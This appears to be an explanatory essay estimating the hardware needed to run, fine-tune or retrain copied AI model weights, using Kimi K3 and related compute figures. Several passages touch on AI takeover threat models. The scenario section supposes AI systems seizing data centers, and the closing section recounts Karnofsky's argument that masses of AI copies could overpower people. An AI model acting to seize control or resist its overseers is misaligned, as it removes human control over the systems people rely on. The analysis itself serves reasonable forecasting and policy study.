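# Training Compute, Inference Compute and the Use of Captured AI Models

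## What a copied model is and what its holders would need

Training compute is the calculation that sets an AI model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up the model. Inference compute is the calculation that uses the finished weights to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Training one of the most capable models occupies a large data center for months. Running one finished copy takes far less hardware, though still more than most people own. If people held a copy of a capable model's weights but had no large data center, could they run the model well enough for it to be of much use to them?

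The leading American AI companies don't publish their models' weights or sizes, so outsiders cannot directly calculate what holders of a copy would need. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes both. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, came close to the best closed models of that month, so it is the most useful example for this calculation.

### How a model turns text into more text

Software first splits an unfinished sentence, such as "The bridge is closed because of the", into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Short common words usually get one token each, so this sentence probably becomes seven tokens.

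Each token number then points to a list of 7,168 values, and these lists pass through 93 successive layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the values by weights, adds up the products, and mixes in values from earlier tokens, so the list for "closed" comes out differently after "bridge" than it would after "eyes". At the end, every entry in the vocabulary has a score. "Flood" might score high and "spoon" low. Software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the sentence, and repeats the process for the next token.

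The seven input tokens can go through the layers together because all of them are known from the start. This stage is called prompt processing. The model then has to produce the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This stage is called generation.

The model multiplies values by weights and adds the results. If the values 2 and 3 arrive at a point where the weights are 0.5 and −1, the result is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Different weights would give a different result, and everything a model can do depends on a great many weights having suitable values. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with decimals is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). In a long sum, each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes roughly two FLOP for every weight used.

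Engineers also call the weights parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. At two FLOP per active parameter, this takes about 208 billion FLOP per token. That figure excludes the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. All but one of K3's 93 layers contain 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component in each of these layers sends each token through 16 of them. Two additional shared experts process every token. Based on the dimensions on the model card, each expert has about 33 million weights, so 896 experts in each of 92 layers have about 2.7 trillion, which is nearly the whole model. A single token uses less than 4 percent of K3's weights,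 but the holder of a copy still has to keep all of them readily accessible because the next token may go to different experts.

Training starts from random weights, which produce gibberish. The training software runs existing text through the model, compares the model's scores for the next token with the token that really came next, and shifts the weights slightly so that token would have scored higher. It repeats this on more text. The first and largest stage of training for K3's predecessor covered 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts went. When developers stop training, the weights stay as they are, and the machines that produced them are free for other work.

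### Copying a model and running it

A trained model is a set of ordinary files. Moonshot AI's release of K3 lists 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes. The weights are in 96 of them, most about 17 gigabytes each. Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits, or half a byte. At half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. Most of the remaining space is used by scaling factors and the extra bits for a minority of weights stored at higher precision.

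A single two-terabyte drive holds all of this. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, and about a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. The copy is exact, and making it leaves the original intact. Whoever holds the copy has the result of the training without having paid for it. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) presents this as the main attraction of open weights for businesses.

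But the files on the drive produce no output until a machine runs the model. To generate a single token, the machine has to carry out those 208 billion operations and bring the right weights from memory to the processor in time to do so. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, recommends running the model on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. That recommendation is for serving many customers efficiently and doesn't establish the minimum hardware one user would need.

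Moonshot's launch of K3 showed that a company can make as many copies of a model as it likes and still lack the machines to run it for everyone who wants to use it. Three days after presenting K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At the time, it was planning to give the weights away to everyone.

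People can also use a model without having its weights. Customers could use K3 on Moonshot's servers from July 16, but the company had scheduled the release of the weights for July 27. Until then, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Nearly everyone uses closed models this way today, and they can do so only as long as whoever controls the servers allows it.

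### The scenario

Suppose a group of people has lost control of the large data centers to a hostile government, a company, or AI systems acting on their own. Who took them makes no difference to a calculation about hardware. The group can no longer use any model over the internet, but it has a copy of a capable model's weights and the remaining home computers, workstations, and perhaps some servers in offices and universities. A captured model is one copied by people who did not train it and do not control the hardware it ran on. Its holders can't use it until they find a big enough machine. After that, it needs only electricity, and they can run as many copies as they have machines for.

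Two assumptions keep the question to hardware, and both of them favor the holders.

The first is that the copy is complete. K3's release includes a configuration file and the code that prepares text and images for the model, but users can still run it incorrectly. Moonshot AI trained K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and warns that output quality may become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass that reasoning back. People who had copied only the weights of a closed model would have to work out such requirements without documentation.

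The second assumption is that the model does what its holders ask. Even a model that its developer gives away may not always do so. Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations, meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A captured model might also refuse to work for its new holders. Faster hardware would not solve that problem, so any estimate based on hardware alone is an upper limit on what the copy is worth.

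With those matters set aside, a captured model has to pass three tests.

1. **Does it fit?** The machine, or a group of linked machines, needs somewhere to keep 1.56 terabytes of weights and a way to get at them quickly. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of working memory, about a fiftieth of that at best. Whether slower storage can make up the difference depends on the second test.
2. **How fast does one running copy work?** A running copy is one instance of the model working on one task, and its speed is the number of tokens it generates per second. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so even a short reply can involve a lot of generation.
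3. **How many copies can run at once?** This is not the same as the number of machines. A weak machine may manage only a fraction of a copy, and a strong one can work on many tasks side by side.

Figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, illustrate the last two. K3 generated about 132 million tokens to complete the nine evaluations in the company's main test. A single copy producing 10 tokens per second, somewhat faster than most people read, would need about 153 days to generate that many. At that speed, 150 copies would need about a day.

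Running more copies saves time on a test because the questions are independent of one another. It does not speed up one long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the previous one. A group that wanted to search a thousand documents would therefore care most about the third test, while a group that needed a single difficult plan by the evening would care about the second.

### How good Kimi K3 is

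K3 can stand in for a captured model because its weights are public, its dimensions are known, and it was close to the most capable models when it was released. Nobody captured K3 itself. Moonshot AI's license lets anyone copy, run and modify it for free, with extra conditions for large businesses.

Estimates of how close K3 comes to the leading models are fairly consistent. In July 2026 it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several evaluations into one number. It ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the three models were within three points of each other. The next best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. It is much smaller, at 753 billion parameters, so people with little hardware might well prefer it despite its weaker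 results.

Moonshot's own results are more mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests tasks done through a computer's command line, the three models are practically tied, with K3 at 88.3, Fable 5 at 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8 in the model card. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scores 23.4, below Fable 5 at 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3. The comparison is imperfect because the models ran inside different supporting software, and some of Fable 5's results include tasks that fell back to a weaker model. Still, Moonshot had little reason to understate its product, and it concedes in its announcement that K3 trails both rivals overall and that users will notice the gap.

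Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, in November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with a much larger final stage of training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the same parameter counts as for K3, 2.8 trillion in total and roughly 104 billion active. The hardware calculations for K3 therefore apply, at least approximately, to K3.1 Pro. A group with enough hardware to run K3 in July could have run a better model in November without buying anything.

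The closed models also improved, and by more. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, while K3.1 Pro had 46. The new version uses different tests, so this 46 cannot be compared with K3's 57 in July. The best closed model's lead over the best open one had grown from 3 points to 12, though part of that may come from the change of tests. On some tasks the lead is very small. Moonshot reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder successor to the command-line test, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for Astra.

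Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of these stronger models, and test scores do not reveal them. A stronger model need not be larger, since K3.1 Pro is better than K3 at the same size. If a captured model is larger, the figures for K3 would need adjusting, because the space a model takes up grows with its total parameters and the arithmetic for each token grows with its active parameters. A model with twice K3's total parameters and the same number active, stored in the same way, would take up about 3.1 terabytes but need roughly the same 208 billion FLOP per token as K3.

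## What it takes to train a frontier model

If the holders of a captured model could train a new model themselves, they could replace their copy when it fell behind, and losing the large data centers would matter much less. Running a model is a poor guide to what training one would take, because training involves several things that inference doesn't.

### One training step

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. Each step uses a fixed amount of text, called the batch. *Kimi K2* reports a batch of 67 million tokens for K3's predecessor.

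A training step begins with the forward pass, in which text goes through the model's layers as a prompt would. The software already has the full text, so it can check the model's predictions at many positions at once. It then combines the prediction errors into one number, the loss.

The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. In the earlier sum, the values 2 and 3 were multiplied by the weights 0.5 and −1 to give a total of −2. If the right result was 0, both weights should go up. The second should go up more, because raising it by 0.1 would raise the result by 0.3, while raising the first by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.2. Changing the weights to 0.7 and −0.7 brings the result to −0.7, which is closer to 0.

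In a real model, the values 2 and 3 would come from an earlier layer, whose weights also need correcting. The backward pass therefore makes two calculations at each weight, one for the weight itself and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. This is twice as much work as the forward pass, a ratio that also appears in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of training runs and AI hardware.

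No single chip could process 67 million tokens in a reasonable time, so groups of chips each handle a share of the batch and compute different gradients. The groups have to exchange and average these gradients before changing any weights, or each would train a different model. A program called the optimizer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins.

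K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens at 67 million tokens per step, which comes to about 231,000 steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so extra chips can shorten a step, but the steps still have to run in order.

### The rule for training compute

The forward pass takes about two FLOP per active weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. The optimizer runs only once per batch, so it adds little. This gives a simple rule:

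training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so its first stage of training took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A graphics card doing 10^14 useful FLOP per second would take about 950 years to do this. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters. If Moonshot AI had trained it on the same number of tokens, this stage would have taken about 10^25 FLOP.

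The rule leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with earlier ones, and it covers only training on existing text. Later stages, in which the model attempts tasks, need extra arithmetic to generate the attempts.

Ten thousand such cards, cooperating perfectly, would cut the 950 years to 35 days. Renting the chips would also be inexpensive by the industry's standards. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the H800, the chip Moonshot used for K2, rents for $1.50 to $3 per hour and that training runs get 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed. At 25 percent, K2's run would take 3.3 million chip-hours and cost $5 million to $10 million. Ten thousand scattered cards couldn't do the same job, mostly because of limits on memory and communication.

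### Memory and fast links

A machine that only runs K2 needs room for the model's weights and some working space. The weights would take up about half a terabyte at half a byte each, which is how Moonshot stores most of K3.

Training changes each weight by amounts too small to record in four bits. Moonshot therefore kept K2's weights at two bytes each during training and the gradients at four. For a little over a trillion parameters, that comes to about 6 terabytes. This figure includes all the parameters, not just the active ones, because every expert has to be trained even though each token uses only a few. The optimizer also keeps a running average of past gradients for every weight, which would add another 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

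The backward pass also needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. Moonshot recalculated the ones that took little compute to recalculate, compressed others to eight bits, and moved the rest to the 2 terabytes of ordinary memory in each eight-chip server. It spread the weights and gradients over groups of 256 chips. Under the same scheme, K3's weights and gradients alone would fill about 17 terabytes, eleven times the size of the files Moonshot released.

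All these chips have to stay synchronized, because each training step can't begin until the gradients from the previous one have arrived. Each server in K2's cluster had eight links of 400 gigabits per second to the other servers, which together could in theory carry a complete set of K2's gradients in about ten seconds. A home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would need more than six days. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and found that training it this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

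### Frontier runs in 2026

K2 took little compute to train by frontier standards. Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as K2's first stage. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably larger still. OpenAI described it as its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports plans to bring another 400,000 online. *GPT 6*, a commentator's fact sheet, estimates that the first stage ran from about January to July and that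 later training continued into August.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the total FLOP. If each chip sustained 10^15 useful FLOP per second, ten times the graphics card above, 100,000 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in six months. The chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the real total could be twice as high. It could also be much lower if only some of the chips ran for the whole period. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the estimate is at least in line with the trend.

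The power needed is easier to estimate. A rack of 72 such chips draws roughly 140 to 180 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips draw about 200 to 250 megawatts before cooling. That would power 160,000 to 200,000 American homes, based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's whole fleet, which also serves its customers, drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Cost estimates vary widely depending on what they include. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That method charges each run only for the share of the chips' working life it uses, but someone must first buy the chips and build the site. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, which has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia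 H100 chips, cost $35 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The final run is only part of the expense, because developers first pay for experiments, synthetic training data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3 and 22.6 percent. A group that copies what others have worked out can skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

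Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so it is harder to say how much of a frontier run now goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its attempts at tasks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift toward it after years in which progress came mainly from more training on text. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into training the base model on text. But Cursor started from an existing base model, and its ratio may not hold for OpenAI or Anthropic.

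This shift also means that a better model doesn't always need a bigger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. That is mildly encouraging for people without data centers, though GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably still took more compute than GPT-4.5's.

### Training over the internet

Several groups have trained models by pooling the machines of many scattered people, and the results are better than the 5,000-year figure would suggest.

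In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. The researchers worked around the slow links in two ways.

First, the participants exchanged results less often. Each trained a whole copy of the model alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, before they combined their changes.

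Second, they sent only a small part of each change. The software divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using two bits for each value and twelve for its position. It saved the remainder and added it to the next round, so small changes in a consistent direction would eventually be sent. This shrank each exchange by a factor of 146. Together with the less frequent exchanges, it cut traffic more than 4,000-fold. With 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, each exchange took 70 seconds, and the chips spent about 94 percent of their time computing.

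Because strangers could take part, the organizers also needed a defense against useless or dishonest contributions. A validator tested whether a participant's changes improved the model's predictions, and gave a negative score to anyone whose changes helped more on random text than on their assigned text.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. So the method works, but it produced a model roughly comparable to one from 2023. By the rule of six, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of K2's total and about a thousandth of Grok 4's.

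| Model | Where its developers trained it | Training FLOP | Years on one card at 10^14 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 150 |
| Kimi K2, first stage | One cluster | 3 × 10^24 | 950 |
| Grok 4 | Large data center | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (rough estimate) | Large data center | 1.6 × 10^27 | 500,000 |

Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs, data-center chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, so a home computer wouldn't have been enough. About 17 participants contributed at any one time. They exchanged results through a storage service run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. People who had lost the data centers might not be able to use that service.

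The method also limits the size of the model. Every participant has to hold the whole model and the data structures used to train it, so the smallest machine in the network determines how large the model can be, as Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out. For K3, each participant would need at least 17 terabytes of fast memory, or about eleven B200 servers.

Macrocosmos, another company working on decentralized training, instead split a model across machines, so that each held only some of the layers and passed intermediate values on to the next. This gets relatively easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the number of values to send but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend more of their time computing and less of it waiting. With 48 older A100 GPUs in five American data centers, Orion-100B reached 100 billion parameters and about 65 percent of the speed of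 centralized training, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, which called it the largest decentralized run ever publicly announced. (0G, a competitor, says its own system scaled to 107 billion parameters in 2025.)

Orion is good evidence that people can split a large model across the internet, but it is weak evidence that they can train one well, because a large parameter count doesn't mean that a model got much training. If all of Orion's parameters are active and each of its 48 A100s sustains 10^14 FLOP per second, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B did would take more than four years.

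The best argument for scattered training is that a lot of hardware might join. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, nearly seven times the compute used to train K2. But training is less efficient when participants work separately and combine their results only occasionally. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute for the same result. A volunteer project of record size would then have just about enough compute to train another K2, which is worse than what the holders already have. It would also have to solve the memory problem for home computers.

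Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about decentralized training as a technique. It found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute at the frontier had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doesn't expect this to happen, because it doubts that such networks could gather enough machines this decade. The outlook is worse than that forecast for people who have lost the large data centers, since most of the machines in these runs came from data centers.

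### Adjusting a finished copy

The holders can fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on their own text or tasks, instead of starting from random weights. Fine-tuning all of K3's weights would again require the 17 terabytes for weights and gradients. To avoid this, engineers usually leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of additional ones, called adapters.

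A table of weights with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, matching the length of K3's lists of values, holds 51 million weights. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an adapter for this table consists of two thin tables, for example one of 7,168 by 16 and one of 16 by 7,168. Together they have about 229,000 weights, less than half a percent of the original. The values go through both the original table and the adapter, and the software adds the results. Only the adapter changes during training, so only it needs gradients and optimizer data. Four adapters of this size in each of K3's 93 layers would have 85 million weights and, with their gradients and optimizer data, take up about 1.4 gigabytes, which fits easily on a gaming card.

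The original weights still have to be in memory, because both the forward and backward passes use them. A trillion-parameter model at half a byte per weight takes up about 520 gigabytes, so a single server with eight H200 GPUs, which have 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, could hold it with room for the intermediate values. K3's 1.56 terabytes slightly exceed the memory of a server with eight B200s, so it would need two such servers. In principle, the weights could be kept in slower memory, because fine-tuning processes many tokens together and each read of a weight serves all of them, but every step would take longer.

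The backward pass can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, which reduces the compute from six FLOP to about four per active weight for each token. Training K3 on ten million tokens, the length of perhaps 75 novels, would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than twelve hours at 10^14 FLOP per second.

With an adapter, the holders could teach their copy the terms of a specialized field, the format of their records, or the use of an unfamiliar tool. Making it much more capable in general would be harder, but it wouldn't require a larger model. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a much larger final stage of training. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines better than training on text does, because each machine runs its own copy of the model, attempts tasks, and sends back text instead of gradients. Epoch AI reports that in the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines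 generated attempts this way to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. If the holders trained only adapters, they could send each update to all the machines as a file of about 170 megabytes.

But every participating machine would have to run K3, and run it fast. Suppose the holders wanted a million attempts at 20,000 tokens each. At 10 tokens per second each, 150 copies would need about five months to write them, using the holders' whole capacity for an improvement of unknown size. The training might be worthwhile for one narrow skill that they needed constantly and for which software could check the answers automatically.

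So the holders can adjust their copy but can't build its successor, and its abilities will stay close to what they were when it was copied. Better instructions, tools and reference documents would help them get more out of it, but whoever has the data centers can do all of that and train new models as well. The best closed models seem to have pulled further ahead of the best open one in the months after K3's release, even though Moonshot AI was still training new models, which the holders of a captured model could not do.

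## How much cheaper running a model is than training it

The arithmetic in a training run would be enough to run the finished model on three times as many tokens as the training covered. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two, because it needs only the forward pass. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, use the same approximations. For a model with N active parameters and D training tokens:

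training FLOP ÷ inference FLOP per token ≈ 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out, so only the amount of training text matters. The first stage of Kimi K2's training covered 15.5 trillion tokens, so 3D is about 46 trillion. A single copy generating 10 tokens per second would take about 147,000 years to produce that many. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 generated around 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, OpenAI's customers would generate 46 trillion in about two and a half days.

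### From tokens to copies

Suppose the first stage of K2's training took 60 days. It would have required about 2,300 H800 chips running at 25 percent of their peak speed. If the same chips then ran K2 for another 60 days, they could process 46 trillion tokens, or about 9 million per second. That is enough to run about 900,000 copies of K2 at 10 tokens per second each.

The 60-day training time is a guess. If the run took 120 days, the cluster was half as big and could run half as many copies. The number of copies also depends on the speed chosen, and at 50 tokens per second there would be 180,000.

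The calculation also assumes that the whole cluster is used to run copies, which a company with customers could hardly do. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A hostile owner with no customers would be freer to use the cluster this way.

Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model, because memory limits them. The assumption that the two rates are equal is therefore the most doubtful one.

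### What changes the ratio

A developer with more training compute can use it for a larger model, more training text, or both. If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, each grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute gives ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The larger model then takes ten times as much compute to run per token, but if each model's training compute were used to run it instead, the larger model would process ten times as many tokens as the smaller one.

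Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. If this relation holds, frontier models would need about 2.2 times as much compute per token each year. A cluster five times as large could still run 2.2 times as many copies of the new model as the old cluster could run of the old one.

The usual reason for growing both together is a 2022 result known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that its authors trained to demonstrate it. It relates a model's prediction error to its parameters N and training tokens D:

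error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would have, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many small training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. For a fixed amount of training compute, error is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter.

That rule leaves out the compute used to run the model after training. Sardana and colleagues hold the model's error constant and look for the model size N and number of training tokens D that minimize total compute, 6ND + 2NI, where I is the number of tokens the model will process for customers. When I is large, most of the compute is in the 2NI term, which falls only if the model gets smaller. So a developer who expects heavy use should train a smaller model on more text.

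In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for customers. Using a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text would cut the total arithmetic for training and inference by 28 percent. Training would take about 29 percent more arithmetic, but each token processed afterwards would need 55 percent less. A cluster of a given size could run 2.2 times as many copies of the smaller model as of the larger one.

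Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving as this ratio rose, though only the smallest, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. At extreme ratios, they improved more slowly than formulas based on ordinary training runs would predict.

Developers now train models of a given size on much more data. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. Both families include a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes the same compute per token to run in either version. But the compute used to train the Llama 2 version could run it for about 6 trillion tokens, while the figure for the Llama 3 version is about 45 trillion.

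Mixture of experts further reduces the compute needed per token. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token, each token would take 5.6 trillion FLOP instead of 208 billion, or 27 times as much. Training compute per token falls by the same factor, so the ratio of training to inference compute doesn't change directly. But a developer can raise the ratio by using the saved compute to train on more text.

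K2 shows the combined effect. With the same training compute, a conventional model with 20 training tokens per parameter would have about 158 billion parameters, all of them active, and 3.2 trillion training tokens. That compute would be enough for 9.5 trillion tokens of inference, about a fifth of K2's 46 trillion. The choices that make K2 cheap for Moonshot to serve would also help anyone who copied it, at least by reducing the arithmetic needed to run it.

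Reinforcement learning adds training compute without adding parameters. The model first generates an attempt, which takes two FLOP per active parameter for each token, and then learns from it, which takes six. Each token of an attempt thus takes as much compute as four tokens of ordinary use, and attempts that the developer discards also use compute. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, K2's total training compute would equal the compute needed for 93 trillion tokens of inference, instead of 46 trillion for pretraining alone.

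However, models trained this way often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the tokens needed per task rose tenfold and the tokens available only doubled, the models could complete only a fifth as many tasks. Counts of copies don't reflect this, because a copy that spends an hour reasoning about one question counts the same as a copy that answers sixty questions in an hour.

### Trading training for inference

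Training a smaller model for longer is one of several ways to spend more on training and less on inference. Developers can also do the reverse, for example by having a model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that because of these options, AI companies should spend similar amounts on training and inference.

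Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training lets it serve customers equally well with a tenth of the inference, it can use 10 units on each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. A company that used far more compute on training than on inference could likewise reduce its total by training less and using more inference.

Training can also replace inference at a rate other than one for one. If ten times as much training cuts the inference needed by a factor of 100, then 1 percent more training saves about 2 percent of inference. Total spending is lowest when that extra training costs as much as the inference it saves, which happens when the company spends two-thirds on training and one-third on inference. One kind of spending would be more than ten times the other only if the exchange were more lopsided than most of the evidence suggests.

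Epoch AI noted that one training run happened to take about as much compute as ten months of use at OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one.

The later estimates for GPT-5 fit less well. Epoch AI put OpenAI's hardware for running models at about 44 percent of its total, so the split between running and training is roughly even only if training includes experiments as well as final runs. The hardware for running models could do about 10^25 FLOP a day, so in a year it would do seven times the arithmetic of Grok 4's training run.

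Epoch AI also points out that the known ways of saving on inference could run out, and that companies have to choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it.

The holders of a captured model can't add much training, but they can use more inference on each task instead. Repeated attempts work best when software can easily check the answers, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. For such tasks, Epoch AI's figures suggest that up to a million times more inference can replace a thousand times more training.

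At that rate, matching a model with ten times the training compute would take a hundred times as many tokens. A task that took one copy an hour would then take that copy four days, or a hundred copies an hour, since the attempts are independent. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can replace only about a tenfold increase in training compute. All these figures are older than reasoning models like K3, so developers have probably already used up part of the gain.

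### How many copies could a training cluster run?

The gap between training compute and inference compute has become important to arguments about how quickly AI could change the world. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, uses it to argue that AI systems could overpower people by being very numerous, even if they weren't smarter than people.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The training compute would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use that amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

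The same calculation for K2 gives 147,000 copies for a year, about two thousand times fewer. By the 3D rule, a language model running at 10 tokens per second would need about 33 quadrillion training tokens to reach Karnofsky's ratio, unless reinforcement learning supplied much of the training compute. Karnofsky took the inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with the human brain, and chose values consistent with such AI arriving early, around 2036. These values describe a system trained with two thousand times the compute of Grok 4, so they are a poor guide to how many copies of a 2026 model its owner could run.

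Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He first made the claim in a 2024 essay and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

The 100,000 chips reported for GPT-6 Astra could process about 480 million tokens per second, assuming each chip performs 10^15 useful FLOP per second and Astra uses 208 billion FLOP per token, as K3 does. Astra's actual FLOP per token is unknown. That throughput is enough to run 4.8 million copies at 100 tokens per second each, about twelve times the speed of human thought by Epoch AI's estimate of 380 words per minute. So Amodei's figure of millions of copies is plausible on arithmetic alone, at the lower end of the speed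 range and for a model that needs about as much compute per token as K3.

Epoch AI compares the work of GPT-5 copies with that of people, using an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5. That figure combines an estimate based on OpenAI's hardware with one based on its message counts. A person thinking at 380 words per minute processes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5's tokens were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI could deploy 80 million digital workers.

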